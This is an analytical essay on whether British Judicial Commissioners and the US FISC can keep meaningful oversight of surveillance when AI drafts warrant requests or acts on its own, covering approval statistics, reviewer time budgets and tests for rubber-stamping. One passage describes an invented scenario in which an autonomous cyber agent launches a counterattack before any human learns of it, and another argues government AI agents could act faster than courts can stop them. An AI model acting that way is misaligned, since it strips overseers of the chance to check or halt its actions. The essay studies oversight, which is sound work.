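# Whether human approving bodies can keep pace with AI-driven state actions

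## Who approves covert state action today, and what AI changes

Many democracies require a judge to approve secret surveillance before an agency can intercept someone's calls or messages. Because the target does not know about the request and cannot contest it, the judge is usually the only person outside the government who examines it in advance. In the United Kingdom, Judicial Commissioners, who are serving or former senior judges, review warrants under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. A minister's decision takes effect only once a commissioner has also approved it, an arrangement lawyers call the double lock, or second lock. In the United States, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC) rules on government requests for foreign intelligence surveillance.

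Both approving bodies developed to handle requests written by human officials, at the pace humans can write them. AI systems can now do part of that work, and some can act without a request. How this affects approval depends on what the approvers are meant to check, which is easiest to see by following a single case through each system.

### A British warrant

The UK government's *Interception of communications code of practice* (2025) gives an example in which intelligence suggests that a British company is exporting in breach of sanctions. Investigators want to intercept traffic across the company's whole network because they do not know which employees are involved and many staff work away from the office.

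Only nine British authorities can seek such a warrant, including the Security Service (MI5), the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, and HM Revenue and Customs. An official writes the application, which should identify the legal ground, give the background to the investigation, describe the communications sought and explain why less intrusive means would not be enough. It should also address collateral intrusion, meaning the loss of privacy for people who are not of interest to the investigation (here, most of the staff). The official must present the case fairly and make reasonable efforts to take account of information that weakens it. More than one person inside the agency then reviews the draft.

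The Secretary of State, a senior minister, must then personally authorise the warrant. The minister must consider it necessary on one of a few permitted grounds, chiefly national security or preventing or detecting serious crime. The minister must also consider the intrusion proportionate to what the investigation could gain, and it cannot be proportionate if investigators could reasonably get the same information by less intrusive means.

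Outside urgent cases, the warrant has no force until a Judicial Commissioner approves it. Under section 23 of the Act, the commissioner reviews the minister's conclusions on necessity and proportionality. The commissioner must apply the same principles as a court would on judicial review, and take enough care to meet the Act's general duties on privacy. This means asking whether the minister could lawfully and reasonably reach those conclusions on this material, rather than deciding the matter afresh, although British courts review decisions more closely when fundamental rights are at stake. A commissioner who refuses must give written reasons, and the minister can then ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, the judge who heads the body, to decide. Once the warrant is approved, the agency serves it on a telecoms company. If the intercepted traffic shows that only a few employees matter,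 the agency should cancel the warrant and seek narrower ones.

### An American application

Suppose FBI agents suspect an American citizen of working for a foreign intelligence service. Under Title 50 of the U.S. Code, a federal officer must submit a written application, under oath, that sets out the supporting facts. A senior national security official must certify that the information sought is foreign intelligence and that normal investigative techniques cannot reasonably obtain it. The Attorney General must approve the application. Under amendments Congress passed in 2024, the application must also include any potentially exculpatory information the applicant knows of, and a certification that the Attorney General or a designated government attorney has been told of anything that might cast doubt on the application's accuracy.

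The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has published an account of what happens next. Its 11 judges are federal district judges who serve on it part-time and take week-long turns on duty in Washington. Outside emergencies, the government submits a draft application at least seven days before it wants a ruling. It does not learn which judge is on duty until the Friday before that judge's week, so it cannot choose a sympathetic one. A staff lawyer checks the draft against the statute, often telephones the government with questions, and writes an analysis for the judge that points out weaknesses. The judge can then approve the application, demand more information, hold a hearing, appoint an outside expert to argue a point, impose conditions or refuse. The government often revises or withdraws a draft at this stage, before any formal ruling.

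To sign the order, the judge must make the findings that the U.S. Code sets out:

- A federal officer made the application and the Attorney General approved it.
- There is probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and that the target uses, or is about to use, the phone line or account in question. For an American, activities that the First Amendment protects cannot be the sole basis.
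- The government's "minimization procedures", its rules for limiting what it keeps and shares about Americans, meet the statutory definition.
- The required statements and certifications are all there and, where the target is an American, the certifications are not clearly erroneous.

An order against an American lasts at most 90 days before the government has to apply again.

The FISC judge therefore makes an independent finding on probable cause, while the British commissioner reviews a finding that a minister has already made. But both have the same weakness, because each works from a file written by the side seeking the power, and nobody speaks for the target unless the court appoints someone.

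### Approvals that cover many people

The sanctions case and the FBI case each concern one target, but plenty of surveillance covers more. A British "thematic" warrant can cover a group, such as the Code's example of "persons accessing the terrorist website 'X'". Under that warrant, the agency may intercept the communications of anyone it knows to be visiting the site, without new approval for each visitor. This applies only if the minister and the commissioner could foresee the extent of the intrusion when they approved the warrant.

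Section 702 of the American surveillance statute covers foreigners abroad. The court reviews the government's yearly certifications and its procedures for choosing targets, but does not rule on each target. Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (anoni.net community, 2026) explains that collection continues because the court approved a one-year certification in March and the law allows collection until the certification expires.

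Approvals of this kind are general approvals, in which one decision covers a category of actions or a whole programme. They matter for AI because they already let the agency choose individual targets.

### Why legislatures wanted a second approver

Until the 2016 Act, a British minister could issue an interception warrant alone, and a commissioner inspected a selection of warrants afterwards. American presidents once authorised national security wiretaps with no court involved. Both practices face the old objection that nobody should be judge in their own cause. In United States v. United States District Court (1972), the US Supreme Court applied that principle to domestic security wiretaps, ruling that the officials who investigate should not be the sole judges of when to use such intrusive means. The Court did not decide the question for surveillance of foreign powers. Congress legislated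 on that in 1978, after what the Congressional Research Service's *Reform of the Foreign Intelligence* (2014) describes as sweeping investigations into perceived executive-branch surveillance abuses.

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argues in Just Security's *The Double Black Box* that secrecy leads to sloppiness and groupthink even among officials acting in good faith, and that outsiders with different missions help correct for it. Officials who expect a sceptical approver also have a reason to write down their grounds, and to drop cases where those grounds look weak, before the approver reads anything.

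### What counts as an AI-driven state action

An AI-driven state action is an official act that an AI system selects, proposes or carries out. Such systems differ greatly in their consequences for a judge.

An AI that names surveillance targets might search phone records, travel data and social media, then list people who appear to belong to a smuggling network. If each name needs its own warrant, the judge has more requests to review. If a thematic warrant already covers all the names, interception can start with no new approval, and who is intercepted depends on whom the system has matched to the warrant's description.

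At the next step, an AI that drafts and files warrant requests reads the case file and writes the application, including the paragraphs on proportionality and collateral intrusion. British and American law still require a person at the end of this process. In Britain only someone who holds office under the Crown may apply, and in America a federal officer must swear to the facts. But the officer swears the same oath whether they spent two weeks assembling the file or are signing their fortieth machine-written file of the day.

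AI agents are systems that carry out a task through many steps on their own. *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2025), imagines such an agent at US Cyber Command. At 3:47 a.m. a foreign military AI probes the control systems of the eastern electrical grid. The American agent detects the intrusion within 30 milliseconds and estimates a 99.7 percent probability that it is reconnaissance for an attack. Less than a second later it has rejected milder responses and chosen a counterattack, under authority that officials delegated beforehand. Within three minutes it has disrupted the other side's air defences, communications and power grids. A human officer learns of the counterattack at 3:51, and the president learns of it at breakfast.

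The scenario is invented. The FISC does not approve military operations against foreign networks, so no judge would have been involved even if humans had carried out the operation. The people removed from the decision are the officer and the president. British law does require a judge's approval for some hacking. An intelligence agency that breaks into a device to obtain communications or other data generally needs an "equipment interference" warrant, which goes through the double lock, so a fully autonomous agent would need the commissioner's approval.

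How approval can work depends on whether a person makes a decision between the system's output and its effect on somebody. Target-naming and drafting systems advise an official, and they add to an approving body's load, meaning the number of requests relative to the time it has to examine them. A cyber agent acts without producing individual requests, so a judge can only approve the system or a class of operations beforehand, or review what the agent did afterwards. The distinction is less clear in practice, because an official who accepts every recommendation has left the decision to the system.

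### What agencies are known to use

Little is public about how intelligence agencies use AI. *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published by the London campaign group Privacy International on 3 November 2026, draws on leaked documents, procurement notices and official speeches. It concludes that intelligence agencies appear to use AI to make sense of vast quantities of public and private data, and that the tools can likely map relationships, track and predict movement, and identify targets. The accompanying report adds summarisation and translation to the probable uses. It also finds that UK intelligence agencies can escape parts of data protection, human rights and equality law, and that the Investigatory Powers Act has serious gaps of its own. Privacy International campaigns for tighter rules, and it based its conclusions partly on assumptions drawn from other countries and from what AI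 tools can do. Its key findings do not include the use of AI to draft warrant applications.

Officials have confirmed some uses of AI in general terms. In 2024 the heads of the CIA and MI6 wrote that their agencies used AI for tasks from summarising to finding key information in a "sea of data", and that they were training AI to test the secrecy of their own operations. Brian Leveson, then Investigatory Powers Commissioner, told a 2025 event that AI was transforming the public authorities he oversaw, Computer Weekly reported.

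More detail is public in the United States. Rozenshtein cites FBI algorithms that assess thousands of tip-line calls a day for threat and credibility, and Project Maven, a Defense Department video-analysis programme that lets 20 people do work that once took 2,000. He also cites federal cybersecurity systems that block more than a billion suspicious connection requests a year, or about 32 every second. These systems already act on their own, and nobody thinks a judge should approve each block, because they defend the government's own networks and intrude very little on anyone. The case for a second lock therefore rests on what an action does to the person affected, rather than on its speed or volume.

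### The limits a human workforce imposed

Rozenshtein, who once worked in the Justice Department's National Security Division, argues that practical limits have restrained American presidents at least as much as legal ones. Prosecutors and agencies cannot pursue every violation, so they choose which ones to pursue. A president cannot supervise nearly three million employees, who can stall, quietly resist an order, or never learn what the president wants. He expects AI to remove these limits. Automated enforcement would not need to set priorities, and models trained on the president's statements would check whether every memo matches what the president wants. The other mechanisms he describes are permanent emergencies, enough government messaging to drown out opponents, and secret national security systems too fast for anyone to oversee.

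Rozenshtein has since turned the argument into a research agenda with Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter of the Institute for Law & AI. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) argues that some human subordinates refuse unlawful orders because of conscience, concern for their careers, or fear of prosecution under a later president. Others leak, which is how the public learned of the My Lai massacre and the programmes that Edward Snowden exposed. AI agents would by default neither refuse nor leak. They could also finish an action before a court had time to stop it, and act online without revealing that they work for the government.

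Deeks worries that the people who check national security decisions may not be able to understand them. Classification already hides these decisions from most of the people who might check them, and AI adds a system whose reasoning its own users often cannot follow. She calls the combination a double black box. A FISC judge has clearance to see the classified material, but that will not help much if a model flagged the target and the sworn officer cannot explain why.

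Parts of these legal scholars' forecasts could be wrong. O'Keefe and colleagues present the growth of executive power as a hypothesis and concede that governments adopt software slowly and clumsily. An AI's obedience also depends on how it is designed, and they ask whether developers could build government AI that complies automatically with court orders or reports abuses to Congress. There seems to be less reason to doubt the forecasts about the technology itself. Rozenshtein expected AI to build large software projects and produce advanced mathematical proofs "by 2030 at the latest", and AI systems were doing both within a year of his lecture.

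Human limits have also constrained surveillance. Somebody has to translate and read the intercepts, so an agency has little reason to seek warrants it lacks the staff to use. Several people work on or sign each request before it reaches a judge, and any of them can object. If AI takes over the translating, reading and drafting, more requests become worth making and fewer people check each one, so the judge has more problems to catch and less time for each request. O'Keefe and colleagues list as an open question how courts can keep injunctions effective against a government that acts faster than judicial process. Approval in advance faces the same difficulty, since a procedure designed for human-paced government may not work when the government produces requests, or acts without them, at machine speed.

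## What separates meaningful approval from a formality

If fewer people check machine-written requests before they reach a judge, more depends on whether the judge's own check is real. Critics have long called the FISC a rubber stamp because it approves nearly everything, and its defenders answer that the approval rate doesn't reflect the work behind each order. Approval rates are a poor guide to whether a check is real, so it helps to define a real check first.

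Approval is meaningful when the approver has the time to examine the request, the information to judge it, the competence to understand it and the power to refuse it, and when the review can change what happens. A formality, or rubber stamp, is approval given regardless of the request's merits. Each of the five conditions has a case that makes it harder to apply.

### Five conditions, with a hard case for each

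Approvers have enough time if they can check everything the law requires for the particular request, so the minutes needed vary. When American police want to test a suspected drunk driver's blood, the evidence is disappearing while they wait, and the application follows a set form. A judge who has read hundreds of these could probably check one properly in two or three minutes. Similar speed looks worse in Louisville, Kentucky, where in 2020 a judge signed five "no-knock" warrants in twelve minutes. One allowed police to enter Breonna Taylor's home without announcing themselves, and officers broke down the door and shot her dead. De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley (2025), in *Unwarranted Warrants?*, note that the application offered little or no evidence that Taylor or her boyfriend was dangerous or likely to destroy evidence, which a no-knock warrant requires. A judge checking for that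 evidence could have caught the gap.

More reading would not have exposed the other problem in Louisville. Later investigations found that officers had lied under oath to get the warrant, and a judge who sees only the file cannot tell a true statement from a plausible false one. British approvers have had the same trouble. Keir Starmer (2025), in *Provision of False Evidence by MI5*, a written statement he made as Prime Minister, told Parliament that the High Court had found that MI5 misled the court itself, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal and the Investigatory Powers Commissioner over the case of an agent known as X. The false evidence went to the courts rather than into a warrant application, but the commissioners rely on the same agency for much of what their warrant files contain. MI5's head has since set up a programme of changes, according to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner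 publishes report into Agent X Investigation*. (IPCO is the commissioner's office, which houses the Judicial Commissioners and also inspects the agencies.)

Officials can also withhold material. IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) records that in 2023 the then Foreign Secretary denied the Commissioner certain documents, the first time any public authority had done so. The Commissioner, who knew what was being withheld, challenged the decision and got the documents in September 2024.

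Sometimes the agency does not have the information either. A new type of British warrant lets intelligence agencies search datasets held by third parties, and IPCO warns that the agencies may know little about what those datasets contain. An AI system could also get a fact wrong, and an officer could then swear to it in good faith. A judge who studies such a file carefully is not treating the approval as a formality, but the target gets no more protection than if the judge had signed it unread.

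People learn from experience only if they find out when they were wrong. None of the judges de Figueiredo and colleagues spoke to described a system that would prompt them to check what their approved searches had found. American defendants can challenge a warrant after the fact, but they rarely win. The article cites an older study of 7,500 criminal cases in three states, in which motions to exclude physical evidence succeeded in 0.69 percent of cases. Targets of covert surveillance mostly never learn of it, so judges lack even that feedback and could approve such warrants for twenty years without getting better at it. Britain has partial remedies. A panel of outside technologists advises the commissioners, and IPCO is building a feature into its warrant system that lets a commissioner flag a warrant for inspectors to look at later.

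Judges in both countries have the legal power to refuse, but it is less clear how freely they feel able to use it. The same officers come back to the same judge week after week, and the judge may consider how a refusal would affect that relationship. In a 1979 survey that de Figueiredo and colleagues quote, some American judges reasoned that the police know the facts best and so "the magistrate should generally issue the warrant." A judge who believes this is unlikely to refuse, whatever the law allows. British commissioners depend on the Home Secretary for funding. The Home Secretary signs many of the warrants they review and also sets IPCO's budget, which was cut by about 4 percent for 2025/26. IPCO's report puts the cut in the context of tight public finances, not refusals, but the arrangement would make pressure possible.

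A refusal must also be hard to get around. It achieves little if an applicant can take the same request to a more agreeable judge or get much of the same material without a judge. The FBI can demand some kinds of records through national security letters, which need no court order. It made 29,203 such requests in 2025, according to figures the U.S. Department of Justice (2026) sent to Congress. These letters cannot replace a wiretap because they do not cover the content of calls or messages, but they limit what the court can prevent by refusing a request.

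The remaining condition is that the review can change what happens, which is hard to assess when a careful judge rightly approves everything. Suppose an agency sends 200 requests in a year, all lawful and well supported. The judge reads each file closely, checks it against the statute, finds nothing wrong and signs. The review has changed no outcome, but nobody would want the judge to refuse a few sound requests for the sake of appearances. The test is whether the judge would have refused a bad request, and a year of approving good ones doesn't settle that either way.

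Conversely, a judge could refuse every tenth request without reading any of them. The refusal rate would make the judge look independent, but the approvals would be worthless.

### The rubber-stamp argument

The usual case against approving bodies runs as follows:

1. Judges approve nearly every request.
2. If judges really scrutinised requests, they would refuse noticeably more of them.
3. So judges do not really scrutinise requests.

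The argument that judges don't really scrutinize requests is valid, and by most counts its premise that they approve nearly everything is true. Its weak point is the premise that real scrutiny would produce more refusals, which assumes that many requests deserve refusal.

Human approving bodies may not keep pace with AI-driven state actions, partly because the legal standards they apply are fairly low. American judges must find probable cause, which the Supreme Court has declined to define as a percentage. In a 1982 survey of 166 judges, the average estimate of the certainty required was about 45 percent. The British test, whether the earlier decision was lawful and reasonable, is also forgiving. An honest reviewer applying either test would approve many requests that they would not have made themselves.

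The main reply, though, is that scrutiny can change what applicants ask for without producing a refusal. Police officers gain nothing from requests that a judge will reject, and de Figueiredo and colleagues acknowledge that officers who expect real scrutiny will tend to apply only when they have an argument for probable cause. The FISC's draft stage also gives the government a chance to fix or drop a weak application. In Britain in 2024, intelligence agencies similarly asked IPCO to look at draft applications under new rules for large personal datasets, and IPCO objected to how some of the drafts defined their categories.

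This is a good reply, but it proves less than defenders of these courts sometimes want. It shows that a high approval rate is compatible with serious review, not that serious review takes place. It also depends on applicants continuing to believe that judges scrutinize their applications. If officers gradually notice that their judge signs everything, they have less reason to spend an extra day strengthening a draft. The drafts get worse, and the judge signs those too. The approval rate stays near 100 percent, even though neither the applicants nor the judge is screening the applications.

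Applicants also screen their requests for other reasons, most obviously because applying takes effort. Tech Policy Press argues that the older American process, in which an officer had to reach a judge and answer questions, discouraged weak requests because it took time and energy. Electronic systems, which let an officer apply from a phone, removed much of that effort. An AI system that writes the application would remove most of the rest. The reply to the rubber-stamp argument is therefore weakest when AI writes the applications, unless agencies add a check to replace the effort.

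Internal screening already fails at times. IPCO says the applications it sees show a "consistently high understanding of the statutory requirements", but its 2024 report also describes a case in which the prison service for England and Wales obtained authorisation for intrusive surveillance with an application that gave very little detail. It did not specify where the equipment would go or clearly describe what it was. Officials reportedly gave the minister the details orally, although the official code requires them in writing. One case among hundreds is weak evidence about the general standard, but it shows that a request can pass through a department and get a minister's authority with basic facts missing.

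### One court, two approval rates

Even the claim that judges approve nearly everything depends on which of two sets of FISC statistics one uses. The Department of Justice counts final applications, the signed versions that the government files after any discussion with the court. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts also counts drafts that the government abandoned after learning that the court would not grant them. It counts substantive changes to orders even if the court secured those changes at the draft stage.

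For 2025 the Administrative Office reported 257 proposed applications for electronic surveillance or physical searches. The court granted 157 as proposed, modified the orders in 82, denied 15 in part and denied three in full. It changed or refused 100 in all, or 39 percent. The Justice Department reported 254 final applications for the same year. The government requested electronic surveillance in 250 of these, and the court approved at least some collection in every one, modifying only eight orders. The department's total is presumably three lower because the government never filed final versions of the three applications that the court denied in full.

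The FISC also ruled on three requests for business records in 2025. The Justice Department counted none of them as modified, while the Administrative Office counted all three. A critic could therefore report an intervention rate of zero, and a defender a rate of 100 percent, for the same requests.

The broader count is the better guide to what the court does, because the judge and the government argue mostly over drafts. But it combines minor modifications, such as a new reporting requirement, with serious ones, such as a change to whom or what the government may target. The Administrative Office also leaves out changes that the government makes to the application rather than to the proposed order. If a judge doubts that there is probable cause and the government adds facts that remove the doubt, the court may then grant the order as proposed. This would appear as a plain approval, even though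 it could be the most valuable result of the court's review that year.

British figures come from a later stage, usually after a minister or a law enforcement chief has already decided. According to IPCO's breakdown, the Judicial Commissioners refused 13 of the roughly 7,215 requests they could have refused in 2024, or about one in 555. They asked for clarification from outside the office in 93 cases, and in most of those the applicant supplied enough information or revised the request so that the commissioner could approve it. The 93 cases don't include the commissioners' conversations with IPCO's own lawyers, inspectors and technical advisers.

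| What the figure covers | Requests | Changed, queried or refused |
|---|---|---|
| FISC, proposed surveillance and search applications, 2025 | 257 | 82 modified, 15 denied in part, 3 denied in full (39%) |
| FISC, final applications that included electronic surveillance, 2025 | 250 | 8 modified, none refused (3%) |
| UK Judicial Commissioners, all powers they can refuse, 2024 | about 7,215 | 13 refused (0.2%), 93 queried (1.3%) |

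This table does not show that American judges are far stricter, because a British query differs from an American modification and the commissioners handled about 28 times as many requests. In each figure, very different requests also count equally. A British warrant to intercept one person's phone counts as one request, as does a bulk interception warrant, which lets an agency collect communications on a huge scale. Commissioners approved all 27 of the bulk interception warrants they considered in 2024.

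The deeper problem is that nobody can work backwards from a refusal rate to the quality of the review. If judges never refuse a sound request, then

*refusal rate = share of requests that are defective × share of defective requests that judges catch.*

A refusal rate doesn't show what share of defective requests an approving body catches. The British rate was about 0.18 percent, or 13 refusals. If agencies sent about 14 defective requests that year, the commissioners caught about 90 percent of them and missed one. If agencies sent 1,300, the commissioners caught 1 percent and missed nearly 1,300. Both cases fit the published rate. Inspectors' reports on compliance make the second seem unlikely, but the refusal rate alone can't rule it out.

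Changes over time present the same difficulty. In 2024 the FISC decided 307 surveillance and search applications, and it modified 64 and denied 15 in part, about 26 percent in total. A year later the share was 39 percent. The judges may have become more demanding, or the applications may have been worse or involved harder questions. Congress had also changed the law in April 2024, which may have given the court more to correct.

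### Three minutes in Utah

Time is the one condition that outsiders can sometimes measure, and the best measurements come from ordinary American policing. De Figueiredo and colleagues obtained 33,465 warrant applications from Utah's electronic warrant system, covering March 2017 to January 2020. More than 3,200 officers submitted them, and nearly 120 judges and magistrates reviewed them. The system records, to the second, when an officer submits an application, when the judge first opens it and when the judge decides. The data are unusual because they include the opening time. If a system records only submission and decision, an hour's gap might mean an hour of reading, or two minutes of reading after 58 minutes in court.

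Judges approved 93 percent of the applications on first submission and 98 percent eventually. The median review took three minutes from opening the file to sending a decision, and one in ten took a minute or less.

An average adult reads nonfiction at about 238 words a minute, according to a survey of reading research cited in the study, so three minutes is enough for roughly 700 words. Judges probably read legal text faster than that, and warrant applications repeat a lot of standard language that an experienced reader can safely skip. The researchers accounted for the documents' length and complexity and still concluded that judges had skimmed, or not read in full, at least half of the applications they approved. The result held when they tested the explanations judges offered in interviews, including the simplicity of drink-driving warrants, repeated text, and resubmissions that a judge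 had already seen.

A fast review could still be a good one, so the authors read a random selection of approved warrants. Some were unconstitutionally vague. In others, nobody had corroborated the evidence for probable cause, or the judge had missed important errors in the affidavit. These defects matter more than the timing because they show that judges approved requests they should have caught.

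Nevertheless, the paper stops short of calling the process a rubber stamp. Some applications went through several revisions before approval. Some judges were 15 or 20 percentage points more likely to approve than a colleague in the same district, and some took seven times as long as others. Those gaps would not exist if every judge signed everything. They are hardly reassuring, though, since they suggest that the result of an application depends partly on which judge is on duty.

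The study had the text of only the approved applications, so it could not test whether the refused ones were any worse. It also lacked some sealed warrants. For refused and withdrawn applications, researchers had to infer the reviewing judge from shift patterns, which was impossible in two districts. KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026) reported that members of the Utah judiciary dispute the study's conclusions.

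The study also covers only one state. A reviewer for Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss new work in their field, thinks other American jurisdictions probably share the shortcomings, and older evidence suggests the same. Researchers who observed 84 warrant proceedings for a 1985 study found a median length of two minutes and twelve seconds. Judges were quick long before smartphones and electronic warrant systems spread, so those systems cannot be the main cause of the speed, though they may have affected officers' own screening.

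It is unclear how much of this applies to secret surveillance. A FISC judge normally gets a week's notice and a staff lawyer's analysis, while a Utah judge gets neither. But if an AI system produced surveillance applications in bulk, a FISC judge's work would become more like a Utah judge's, with many similar documents to review, each from a party seeking approval. Fatigue and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking, could further weaken the judge's review.

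### Tests that would expose a formality

The refusal rate doesn't show how many requests are defective or how many of those the judge catches. Planted requests measure the catch rate directly. Somebody with authority over the approving body, such as the Investigatory Powers Commissioner or the FISC's presiding judge, would add a known defect to a realistic request and submit it among the real ones. The defect might be a phone number that belongs to someone else, or a paragraph on collateral intrusion copied from an unrelated case. If the judge approves the request, the organiser cancels the order before anyone can act on it and records a miss.

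Testing whether judges catch defective requests would not take many planted ones. If judges approved all 20 planted requests, their catch rate for defects of that kind would almost certainly be below about 15 percent, because judges who caught 15 percent would miss all 20 less than one time in 25. The organiser should also include sound requests, because otherwise a judge who refuses at random would score better than one who approves everything. The test would also clear careful judges who approve every real request because every one is sound, which an approval rate alone cannot do.

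Tests that plant defects in applications face practical obstacles. Final FISC applications carry a federal officer's oath, and no one should have to swear to a false file for a test. Planting the defects in unsigned drafts would avoid this, but it would test the staff lawyers along with the judge. In Britain, the office of the minister or law enforcement chief who decides first would have to cooperate. Judges may resent being tested. They may also read more carefully while they suspect a test is under way, which is perhaps a reason to run the tests all year.

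The choice of defect also matters. A wrong date or a missing justification tests whether the judge read the document. To test the information condition, the organiser would need to submit a file that looks perfect but conflicts with the agency's underlying records, and see whether the judge asks for those records. A body that catches most visible defects could still miss every hidden one, and the Louisville warrant had both kinds.

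An easier test is to give the same request to two judges who do not know each other's answer. Raw agreement would be misleading, because two judges who each approved 98 percent of requests at random, without reading them, would agree about 96 percent of the time. Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the agreement observed, then divides the result by its maximum possible value. If two judges with those approval rates agreed on 97 percent of requests, kappa would be only about 0.23, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Comparing the judges' objections to borderline requests would be more useful still, because two judges who independently find the same flaw in an application have almost certainly read it.

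Agreement between judges would not be enough to show that their approval is meaningful, since two judges who sign everything agree perfectly. Some disagreement is also legitimate where the law is vague. In the 1982 survey, individual judges put the certainty required for probable cause anywhere from 10 to 90 percent, so two judges could read the same file carefully and still decide differently.

The last test is whether refusals depend on the quality of the request. An independent panel would grade a sample of past requests without knowing what the judge had decided, then compare the grades with the outcomes. If the review was serious, judges should have refused or changed the weakest requests far more often than the strongest, whereas a similar rate at every grade would suggest a formality. The Utah researchers could do only half of this test because they had no text for the refused requests.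 An approving body could do all of it, since its own files contain both the approved and the refused requests.

The British figures show a faint sign of such a pattern. Commissioners refused three of 144 requests to keep legally privileged material, such as a client's exchanges with a lawyer, but only one of 3,059 targeted interception warrants. Privileged material raises harder legal questions, so one would expect careful judges to refuse those requests more often. But four refusals are far too few to prove anything, and the figures compare different kinds of request, not good and bad requests of the same kind.

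AI drafting would make applications harder to grade. A weak application by a hurried officer often has obvious gaps and vague phrases, but a language model can write a fluent, complete-looking paragraph on necessity whether or not the facts support it. Because every application would then read about equally well, the panel would have to check the claims against the agency's own records.

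## How many decisions the approving bodies can examine

Checking an application's claims against an agency's own records takes longer than reading the application, and approvers have only so many working hours. If AI systems send them many more requests, each request gets a smaller share of those hours. Written out as premises, the worry is this:

1. A meaningful review takes some minimum time.
2. Approvers' time is limited.
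3. AI will multiply the requests that reach them.
4. So the time for each request will fall below the minimum.

The conclusion follows only if the increase in requests is large enough. An approving body that has an hour for each request but needs only 20 minutes could properly review three times as many. If approvers have *T* minutes in a year, receive *N* requests and need *m* minutes for each, they can review every request properly only if *N* × *m* is no greater than *T*. Rough values for *T* and *N* are public in both countries.

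### Sixty-five minutes, or one working day

Britain has had 13 Judicial Commissioners since October 2024. According to IPCO, each works 80 days a year, so together they work 1,040 days. In 2024 the commissioners considered about 7,215 requests that needed their approval. If they worked 7.5-hour days and did nothing else, they would have 65 minutes for each request.

The FISC has one judge on duty at a time. The court received 260 requests in 2025, including three for business records, an average of one per working day.

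The table shows how both figures change if the volume grows and nothing else does.

| Volume | UK requests a year | Time for each | FISC requests a year | Time for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 7,215 | 65 minutes | 260 | 7.5 hours |
| 10 times | 72,150 | 6.5 minutes | 2,600 | 45 minutes |
| 100 times | 721,500 | 39 seconds | 26,000 | 4.5 minutes |
| 1,000 times | 7,215,000 | 4 seconds | 260,000 | 27 seconds |

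At 238 words a minute, the reading speed cited in the Utah study, a British commissioner could read about 15,000 words in 65 minutes. With ten times as many warrants and the same total reading time, the commissioner could read only about 1,500 words for each one. That falls to about 150 words at a hundred times the volume and 15 at a thousand times.

The actual British figure is below 65 minutes because commissioners have other duties. In 2024 they carried out 3,265 extra reviews under an agreement that lets British agencies get data directly from American companies. They also considered 658 authorisations for informants and undercover officers to commit crimes, although they cannot refuse these. Spreading the same hours over all this work leaves about 42 minutes for each item, and supporting inspections reduces that further.

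Bulk warrants presumably take longer than average to review, but there are few of them. If each of the 80 bulk warrants for interception, hacking or communications data took a commissioner a full day, the average time for everything else would fall by only about four minutes.

The American figure also leaves out some work, including the yearly review of the section 702 programme. But the FISC has a reserve of judges' time that the British office lacks, because its 11 judges spend most of the year in their own district courts. If all 11 worked full-time on surveillance, the court could take ten times today's requests and still give each one a full day of a judge's time. However, 11 district courts would then each be short of a judge, and the FISC would need many more staff lawyers to analyse the draft requests.

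### How long a review has to take

No British or American statute sets a minimum review time, and the time needed varies with the request, so the calculation has to use an average. If the average British request needs 20 minutes, commissioners run out of time at about three times today's volume; if it needs five, they run out at thirteen times. These limits assume that commissioners now have 65 minutes per request. If they have 42, the limits fall to about two and eight times today's volume. An increase far smaller than a thousandfold would therefore exhaust their time, so the thousandfold scenarios are a distraction, at least for Britain.

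The minimum time per request might fall as requests multiply, though, because many of them would be similar. Suppose an AI system proposes warrants against 50 members of one smuggling network. The judge needs 30 minutes to understand the network and then ten minutes for the details of each person's case. The 50 requests would take 530 minutes, compared with 2,000 if they were unrelated and each required 40 minutes.

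That saving is safe only if the shared part is right. *British spy agency cannot account for thousands of data storage devices* (Martin, 2026) describes a case from IPCO's report for 2025 in which it was wrong. GCHQ was using a method for finding previously unknown suspects that did not work reliably with one unusual internet application. As a result, innocent people came under suspicion of terrorism. In five stops at ports or airports, officers detained people and downloaded the contents of their devices. IPCO concluded that GCHQ could not have foreseen the fault. Requiring a warrant for each of these people, and spending an hour on each file, would probably not have exposed it either, because every file would have relied on the same method.

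The minimum work required for each decision can also rise. Some American companies keep only contact lists and account details, while others can hand over several years of messages. IPCO worried that MI5 gave too little thought to this difference when requesting data under the UK-US agreement. MI5 replied that a commissioner needed to consider only whether it was right to target the person, not each email address or account. IPCO disagreed, and it now requires every authority to state what period of stored data it wants. This improves the review but gives the commissioner one more thing to consider in each of those 3,265 cases.

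### Whether AI is multiplying requests

Published British figures show little sign of an AI-driven surge so far. IPCO says warrant applications stayed roughly level between 2022 and 2024. Use of older, labour-intensive methods has been flat or falling for longer. In 2018, law enforcement agencies authorised 5,627 operations of "directed surveillance", such as covertly following someone in public, compared with 5,154 in 2024. Their authorisations for informants fell from 1,958 to 1,187 over the same period.

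Requests for communications data, which covers the "who", "where", "when" and "how" of a communication but not its content, did grow. A list of the numbers a phone has called is one example of such data. Applications to IPCO and the office it absorbed rose from 226,383 in 2020 to 329,098 in 2024, an increase of 45 percent. IPCO attributes the trend to sustained operational demand, and it expected growth of another 8 or 9 percent in 2025. EconoTimes' *UK Minister Defends Investigatory Powers as Act's 10th Anniversary Nears* (2026) gives the actual total as 349,097, a rise of about 6 percent. Even at 10 percent a year, requests would take about 24 years to grow tenfold.

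These figures are weak evidence about the future, because most of the period they cover came before AI systems could do long tasks on their own. IPCO's inspectors now look for AI tools that help authorities apply for investigatory powers, so it evidently thinks such tools are in use or will be. But nobody has published a count of AI-written applications, and the total number of applications would not reveal them, because an agency could use AI to write the same number with fewer staff.

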